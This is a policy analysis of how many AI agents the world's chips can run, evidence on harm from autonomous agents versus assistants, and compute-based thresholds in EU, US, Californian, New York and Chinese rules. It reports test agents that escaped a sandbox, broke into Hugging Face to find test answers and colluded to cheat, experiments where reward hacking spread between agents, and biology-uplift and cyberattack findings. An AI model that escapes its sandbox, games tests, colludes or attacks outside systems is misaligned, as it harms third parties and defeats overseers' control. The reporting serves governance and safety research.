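The remaining chips run recommendation systems, open-weight models, image generators and much else. A rule that covered only the frontier laboratories would therefore have missed most of the hardware that could run an agent, at least in 2025, but this is changing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together quadruple their compute each year while the world triples its own, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

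### Capacity to run agents

The number of agents that the world's chips can run is growing faster than the chips' arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with measurements of how well each kind of chip runs agents. Capacity for agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity for 8-bit operations, the standard measure of AI compute, grew 2.6 times. Each unit of arithmetic speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

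Nvidia reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an H200 ran 1.4, a factor of 41, although the GB300 is rated for only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia attributes the gain partly to fast links that let 72 chips share a model and its records, and partly to software tuned for them. These are a vendor's results on one model, but together with Li's estimate they suggest that FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run. A hardware threshold set in FLOP/s could therefore permit many more agents from one generation of chips to the next.

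Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because it limits chip production. They then convert the shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

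With today's most capable models, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If each agent runs all 168 hours of the week, it works 4.2 times as long as an employee with a 40-hour week, so this equals roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, a figure Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as an upper bound.

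The estimates assume that all the chips run agents. When Li and Bye calculate revenue, they conservatively assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. Applying that share to the lower range gives 7 million to 33 million agents. The time needed to build data centres may also delay the chips' use. Scarcity is likely to continue in the meantime because, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

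### The hardware for one agent

An agent can need very little hardware at the user's end. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that run in a company's cloud, agents built into online software, agents split between local machines and the cloud, and agents that run entirely on their owner's hardware. Claude Code on a laptop is a split agent, because the laptop edits files and runs tests while the model runs in a data centre. Any working laptop will do, so limiting the user's own machine would not affect the agent's ability.

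Renting a model has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

For an agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware, the first constraint is memory. The machine has to hold all of a model's parameters, including the ones that a given token doesn't use. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which is too much for any gaming card but fits on a server with eight data centre chips of 80 gigabytes each. The larger gpt-oss model needs about 60 gigabytes and fits on one such chip, while the smaller needs about 10 and fits on many gaming cards and some laptops.

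The next constraint is how fast the processor can read the parameters from memory. To write each token for a single user, it has to read every active parameter once. For gpt-oss-20b, with 3.6 billion active parameters at four bits each, that is 1.8 gigabytes per token. A top gaming card reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so it could write at most 1,000 tokens a second. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could write at most 55. Actual speeds are lower, and a long record takes up memory and slows the model further. Still, a gaming card could easily produce the 4.3 million tokens a day in the illustration.

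How much such an agent can do depends on how far models of this size lag behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is the latest estimate of that lag, though it is more than a year old. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for the tests.

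If the horizon of leading models is about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, a model running on a gaming card, with a lag of 6 to 12 months, would have a horizon of about 4 to 13 hours. That estimate is probably too high, because the estimated lag comes from general tests rather than long agent tasks, on which small models may fall further behind. But even GPT-5's 2025 horizon of about two hours is long enough for some useful or harmful unattended work. A hardware threshold low enough to prevent such work would have to cover gaming cards, which would affect everyone who uses them for games or for a private assistant.

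### The hardware for a million agents

On Nvidia's figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a million agents would need about 17,400 GB300 chips and 16 megawatts, or 714,000 H200 chips and 385 megawatts. Either would require a data centre, well beyond what a hobbyist or a small criminal group could own.

More capable models need more chips to run the same number of agents. If Li and Bye's estimates for the two kinds of model assume the same chips, and a GB300 can run 57.5 agents with DeepSeek's model, then it can run only about one to five with the most capable models. A million agents using the most capable models would need 200,000 to 1 million chips. Measured by 8-bit operations, that is between about a third and one and a half times the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

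Limits on chips can therefore restrict how many agents a company or country runs at once, but they can't stop someone from running one. They would also restrict how many people an assistant can serve. An agent writing 30 tokens a second all day uses as many tokens as 65 of the chat users in the illustration, so a service with 65 million such users would need very roughly as many chips as a million agents.

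## Trials and incident reports on harm with and without autonomy

Tighter limits on agents than on assistants make sense only if agents are more dangerous. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that they are, because the risk to people grows as users give up control. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In 2026, AI agents broke into the company's systems.

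### The argument that risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues grade AI systems on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the middle three, the model chooses between paths, picks tools or decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Developers can block dangerous functions in advance at the lower four levels, because they wrote every function the system can use. They can't do this at the top level because they don't know what code the model will write.

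The paper then goes through 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Mitchell and colleagues judge that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with each level of autonomy, while more autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and usefulness. Inaccuracy is present at every level, but an agent's errors can build on one another. As a historical parallel, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems.

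Mitchell and colleagues argue about which systems should be expected to be riskier, but they don't measure rates of harm. They worked from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. Their scale also doesn't account for whether anyone checks what the system does. Claude Code writes and runs new code, so it belongs at their top level even when a programmer approves every command. Feng and colleagues grade by the user's role, so they would put Claude Code at the bottom of their scale when it is used this way.

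Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should always keep some control, though they acknowledge that some favour full autonomy because they think it could offset human error or help to solve problems like hunger and climate change. But control helps only if the person pays attention, and Claude Code's users accepted 97% of its requests to act. It also helps only if the person means well, since an assistant that helps someone make a weapon may be under complete human control at every step.

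### Trials of AI help in biology

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers off. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked by themselves in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

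Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core of the work, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect of AI could be anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Even if AI did double the rate, a trial of this size would probably have had a less than even chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

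The effect was much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's, because only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

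The two results are compatible. AI can supply knowledge that a novice lacks, but laboratory work also takes practised manual skill, and in 2025 the models helped less with that. Both trials used models that are now more than a year old, so current models may well help more.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. This partly supports Mitchell and colleagues, since a malicious novice might get further by handing the computer work to an agent. But it also weakens the case for human control as a safeguard, because a person who knows less than the model may overrule its correct answers and miss its mistakes. In both trials, a person directed the work throughout, so any added danger came from assistance.

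### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities (OpenAI, 2026). The test involved several models, including a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models were supposed to attack only test systems in a closed environment, but they used a great deal of inference compute to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

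According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later reported that its models had also used accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs was one of the affected companies. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, then examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in.

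According to the news site The Decoder, the attack involved roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, and anyone who had to approve the actions would have had many chances to stop them. Autonomy was only one cause, since the models were also unusually capable and persistent, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards.

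The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and AISI discovered an incident of its own a week later.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 test runs | 10 of 122 test runs |
| How it came to light | Security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed unusual activity | A review of old test records | The security team noticed unusual data transfers |
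| Known result | Access to Hugging Face and to accounts on four other services | Access to three organisations' systems | Failed attempts against real people and organisations |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that began with a human mistake. The company told its models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access. The models mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and believes live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

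AISI contained its incident within about an hour of finding it and knew of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports similar cases at Google and Meta that summer. All these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. But Irregular, a company that runs such tests for Anthropic, has also seen agents attack systems in a test network when their instructions didn't mention security.

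### Faster and cheaper attacks

No one in these tests intended to harm an outside company, but criminals do, and they can use agents to work faster. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that advanced AI could transform cyberattacks and defences within months. In September, Martin reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, with no sign yet of a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a marked rise in attacks since September.

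Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) account of attackers using AI agents. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run at scale. They often ran on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave the typical attacker no new abilities. They have also been easy to detect so far, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

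This is good evidence that autonomy can increase danger without giving attackers new knowledge. The attackers could already do each part of the work, but agents removed much of the labour that had limited how often they could attack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than the attackers' goals.

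Rules that require a person to check each action would mostly restrain defenders, because attackers would not follow them. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, points out that an attacker's agent can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and that a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Attackers therefore don't need this check. A defender's agent acts on the live systems it is meant to protect, where a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each action.

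Limits on agents could also take useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own hardware.

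### Why incident reports give no rates

These reports show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. The test incidents come from exercises in which developers asked models to attack something, usually with safeguards off. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached when it published its review had noticed nothing. Anthropic began looking only because of OpenAI's public disclosure, and other developers may have similar cases in records that nobody has searched.

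Even among reports that count test runs, the rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Anthropic's figures work out to one run in 23,500 and AISI's to one in 12. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, across many exercises, while AISI counted only attempts at the exercise where it had found trouble. Neither rate applies to agents that sort receipts or repair software for customers.

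The NCSC's account doesn't give a total from which to calculate a rate either. It describes attacks that organisations noticed and reported, so it may underrepresent agents that are harder to detect.

Harm from assistants is probably even less visible. If someone gets dangerous advice in a private chat and acts on it months later, investigators may never learn that AI was involved. A break-in by an agent, by contrast, leaves thousands of log entries. The larger number of reports about agents is therefore weak evidence that agents do more harm.

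### Cheating that spreads between agents

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the faulty test. It cheated if it broke the instructions by writing code to pass that test.

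Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the record that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

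Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But the outcome depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

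The danger came from contact between agents rather than from the size of the group. With an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. But if each agent independently cheats at that rate, the chance that at least one does rises from about 5% in a team of four to 96% in a team of 256. If the others can see that agent's work, cheating can then become common, which a test of a single agent would not reveal.

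Models differed a great deal, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setup. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Nobody planted anything at OpenAI in July, when one agent started a message board and more than 50 agents were using it within hours to work out how to cheat.

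### Harms from knowledge, unattended action and scale

The harms in these trials and incidents have three sources, and a person's check does something different for each.

Some harms come from AI acting unattended, as when Anthropic's models attacked real companies by mistake. A human check helps most in these cases, because the user doesn't want the harm either. A lighter rule for assistive use would miss few of these cases if users really checked the AI's actions, but it would miss more if it also covered users who approve actions by reflex.

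Scale is a separate source of harm, and the attacks that the NCSC describes depend mainly on it. Having a person check each action limits scale even when that person is malicious, because checking takes time. One person spending a minute on each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face would have needed more than seven working weeks. A lighter rule for assistive AI would still miss harm from large numbers of people who each use an assistant.

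Other harms come from knowledge. In the biology trials, a person chose every step, and a person who wanted to cause harm would have approved the dangerous ones. A lighter rule or an exemption for passive systems, which answer questions but take no actions, would miss this risk almost entirely. A cap on running compute would hardly reduce it either, since a few good answers take so little compute. Only controls on the model itself, such as testing it before release and limiting what it will explain, address the risk from someone who needs only advice.

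## What current thresholds and chip rules count

Most current law on advanced AI controls the model or the hardware. The EU, California and New York start from the compute used in training, and US export rules start from the speed of a chip. Those figures are the same whether or not a user checks the AI's work. Several of the legal texts mention autonomy, usually as a factor that a regulator may weigh or a developer must assess.

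### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act's heaviest duties for models fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

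The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute to within 30% before the main training run begins, since they reserve chips well in advance. One way is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over 90 days at 40% of that peak, one H100 does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so about 3,250 H100s would reach the threshold.

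The Commission also counts later training, because it treats a model as the same model from the start of pretraining through all its provider's later work on it. A company that uses reinforcement learning to turn an assistant into a better agent therefore adds to the existing total. But the provider need not count failed experiments or the training of separate reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If it distils a larger model into a smaller one, it must count the compute used to generate the larger model's outputs, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore acquire much of a 10²⁶ FLOP model's skill at agent work while its own total stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP.

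The European Commission says a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Moonshot's agent model Kimi K2 Thinking, a third would be about 10²⁴ FLOP. Connecting a model to new tools takes no training compute, so a firm can turn a chat model into an unattended agent without taking on a model provider's duties, though it may have duties as the provider of the finished system.

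A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission looks at test results and other details, and advises providers to describe the tools they expect the model to use. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. A developer that offered its model only as an assistant, with a person approving every action, would therefore probably still have to comply, because the approvals restrict the model's actions without reducing its capabilities.

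### Autonomy as a ground for designation

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria, including parameter count, training compute and number of users. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that factors like these "can be decisive".

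So autonomy can bring a model under the EU's stricter rules, whatever its training compute. This could matter for a model like K2 Thinking, whose pretraining compute was well below the threshold. But the designation would apply to the whole model, so its provider would have the same duties whether a student used it to check an essay or a company left it running all weekend. The criterion is also awkward to apply, because a model's tools often come from whoever builds the product around it and can differ between customers.

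The Act has no separate category for agents. Its other main set of rules, which applies to finished AI systems, comes closer to separating assistance from autonomy, but it depends mostly on what a system is for. A system that screens job applicants is normally "high-risk", while one that repairs software usually is not, however long it runs alone. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems with a high-risk purpose, regardless of compute. The exemption covers systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task, prepare for a person's assessment or improve work that a person has already finished, as long as they don't profile people. A tool that tidies up a recruiter's written assessment might qualify, but an agent that rejects applicants would not.

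*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act applies to agents in principle but fits them badly. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but an agent that has already sent a payment may have no safe state to return to. The paper also objects that only model providers have to address misuse, while a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has only general cybersecurity duties. This gap is serious if the danger comes from removing human checks, because the company building the agent usually decides how much a person checks its actions.

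### The 2026 amendments and the first months of enforcement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent summary of the amendments, lists eleven changes, none to the training threshold or Annex XIII. The Commission's page on agents already uses the postponed dates and still relies on point (e), so the autonomy criterion appears to remain in place.

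The amendments also changed who supervises agents. The Commission's AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would normally supervise Claude Code, which Anthropic builds on its own models, but a national authority would normally supervise a start-up's agent running on the same Claude model, even if it worked the same way.

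The European Commission could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal talks with providers as its preferred first step. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out as early as 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models.

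The office has few staff for the amount it must supervise. It had 145 in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP helps identify those providers, but it doesn't show which of their models are running unattended.

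Internal use is a harder case, because the Act's duties begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market. The Commission reads "placing on the market" fairly broadly, to include internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model OpenAI kept for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack, and argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. But a research prototype that a laboratory uses only for testing doesn't obviously fit either description, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

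### California and New York

In the United States, the 10²⁶ threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above that number of operations, and companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. About 17,400 GB300 chips could run a million DeepSeek agents. Each chip does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so together they would do roughly 9 × 10¹⁹, which is below the cluster threshold. A cluster for a million agents might therefore have gone unreported under the order.

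California kept the 10²⁶ figure in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model after the original run. Agent training therefore counts even if the developer calls it a separate project. Efficient training can still keep a model below the threshold, as it did for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. SB 53 has no equivalent of Annex XIII that would let the state cover such a model anyway. Instead, a state agency must review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

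Under SB 53, autonomy affects which risks a developer must assess. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists three kinds of conduct: cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, a model evading the control of its developer or user, and expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which an assistant could give. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves one of these and large-scale harm (around 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), although the summary presents conduct and scale as alternatives. A developer must therefore consider agents and assistants separately, but only for models above the law's compute threshold, and for all of them.

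SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than the EU's rules do. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally (Mayer Brown, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months, according to a California Legislature analysis. These duties suit autonomous agents well because laboratories often use their most capable agents internally before anyone else can.

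New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill combined the 10²⁶ figure with a requirement that a model's training compute cost more than $100 million. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should count in New York too. Lawmakers also replaced much of the rest with California's text, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) finds marked departures, including a new office that can make rules.

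In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act more than three months after the order. But an act of Congress or a court ruling could still override both state thresholds.

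### How US export rules measure a chip

The main figure in US export rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from appearing faster merely because it works with shorter numbers. (The EU's training count makes no such adjustment, and treats every operation equally.)

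The first rules, from October 2022, restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version with slower links that it could sell in China without a licence. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips that were each below the TPP limit.

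Under the 2023 rules, a data centre chip generally needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Slower chips need one if they are dense enough, and the density threshold falls as TPP rises. For chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, the threshold is 1.6.

The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, in place for a few months in 2025, used both kinds of threshold. It would have capped the total TPP that many countries could import and restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of it was due to apply.

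### Why the H20 became a test case

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the 2023 rules. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. It does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed but has more and faster memory.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
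| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The change hurts training much more than it hurts running a finished model. In the earlier example, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days took about 3,250 H100 chips. It would take about 21,700 H20s. But writing text for one user depends mainly on memory speed. Running the larger gpt-oss model requires reading about 2.55 gigabytes from memory per token, so an H100 could write at most about 1,310 tokens a second and an H20 about 1,570, which is about 20% more.

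The H20 loses that advantage when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as when a model reads a long new document or serves many users in one batch. Agents with good caching tend to need memory more than arithmetic, so the H20 suits them reasonably well, though chat services also benefit from fast memory. The chip can also help with reinforcement learning, which spends much of its compute generating attempts at tasks. A limit meant to slow training may therefore miss part of the training that makes models better agents.

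In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed, the speed of its links to other chips or a combination of the two, so the government was now controlling chips based on the features that matter most for running models. It reversed course that summer. Nvidia said in July that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

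In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. The Commerce Department put the policy into a rule the following month. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials would now consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The H200 is well below both limits. The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China at half the volume US customers buy.

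The policy on these chips changed repeatedly between April 2025 and January 2026, so the thresholds may change again. They now include memory speed, which makes the test more relevant to inference than TPP alone. The test still can't separate assistive AI from autonomous agents, because a company that imports an H200 can run both a homework helper and a fleet of unattended agents on it.

### China's approach

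In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued a policy on the development and use of "intelligent agents". Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) describes it as the formal entry of agents into China's regulatory system.

In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules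 and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

A rule like this could treat an agent product more strictly than a chat product built on the same model, because it lists agent technology separately. But the exemptions leave most agent use unrestricted. A foreign customer could still run an agent on a Chinese model over the internet, or download an open-weight model that is already public and build an agent with it. The draft restricts who receives the technology and largely doesn't address whether anyone supervises it.

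### Is training compute still a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds only as a first filter, and would use later testing to decide what safeguards a model needs. They add that training compute tends to rise with the developer's budget, so a high threshold exempts small companies and most university researchers.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, makes the best-known objection, that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed number. Small models regularly outperform large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B, which came out the year before and has over 20 times as many parameters. By the usual formula, the Llama model took about a fifth as much training compute. Much of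 the improvement in AI also comes from tools and longer reasoning after training, which a training compute total doesn't include. Hooker prefers thresholds that change with the models being released, combined with other measures of risk.

A defender can reply that a first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and if it misses a dangerous one, the regulator can still designate that model under Annex XIII. Some of Hooker's alternatives, such as benchmark scores and user numbers, can't replace the filter because they exist only after training. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, more heavily trained models still scored higher.

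These replies work better for the EU's rules than for California's. The Commission can designate individual models and adjust its threshold, while California's figure stays fixed until the legislature changes it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model just under California's threshold today could have abilities that would have needed roughly eight times as much compute when the governor signed the law in September 2025. Hooker's argument against fixed thresholds looks stronger in 2026 than the argument against using compute at all.

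Neither side's argument supports separate training thresholds for assistants and agents. Hooker's point about tools suggests that the difference between assistants and agents often arises after training, so training thresholds can't capture it. Under Heim and Koessler's filter, the testing that follows would assess that difference.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it counts | Would it treat an assistant and an agent on the same model differently? |
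|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | Cumulative training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| EU AI Act: designation under Annex XIII | Abilities and reach, including autonomy and tools | No. Autonomy can help to bring the model in, but the duties then cover both uses |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The system's purpose and its influence on decisions | Sometimes. Some systems that only support a person's work are exempt |
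| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, including later training; revenue for the heaviest duties | Not at the threshold. Developers must assess unsupervised crime and loss of control as separate risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition of a covered model as California's | Not at the threshold |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations; clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | No |
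| US chip export rules, as of January 2026 | TPP, performance density and memory speed | No |
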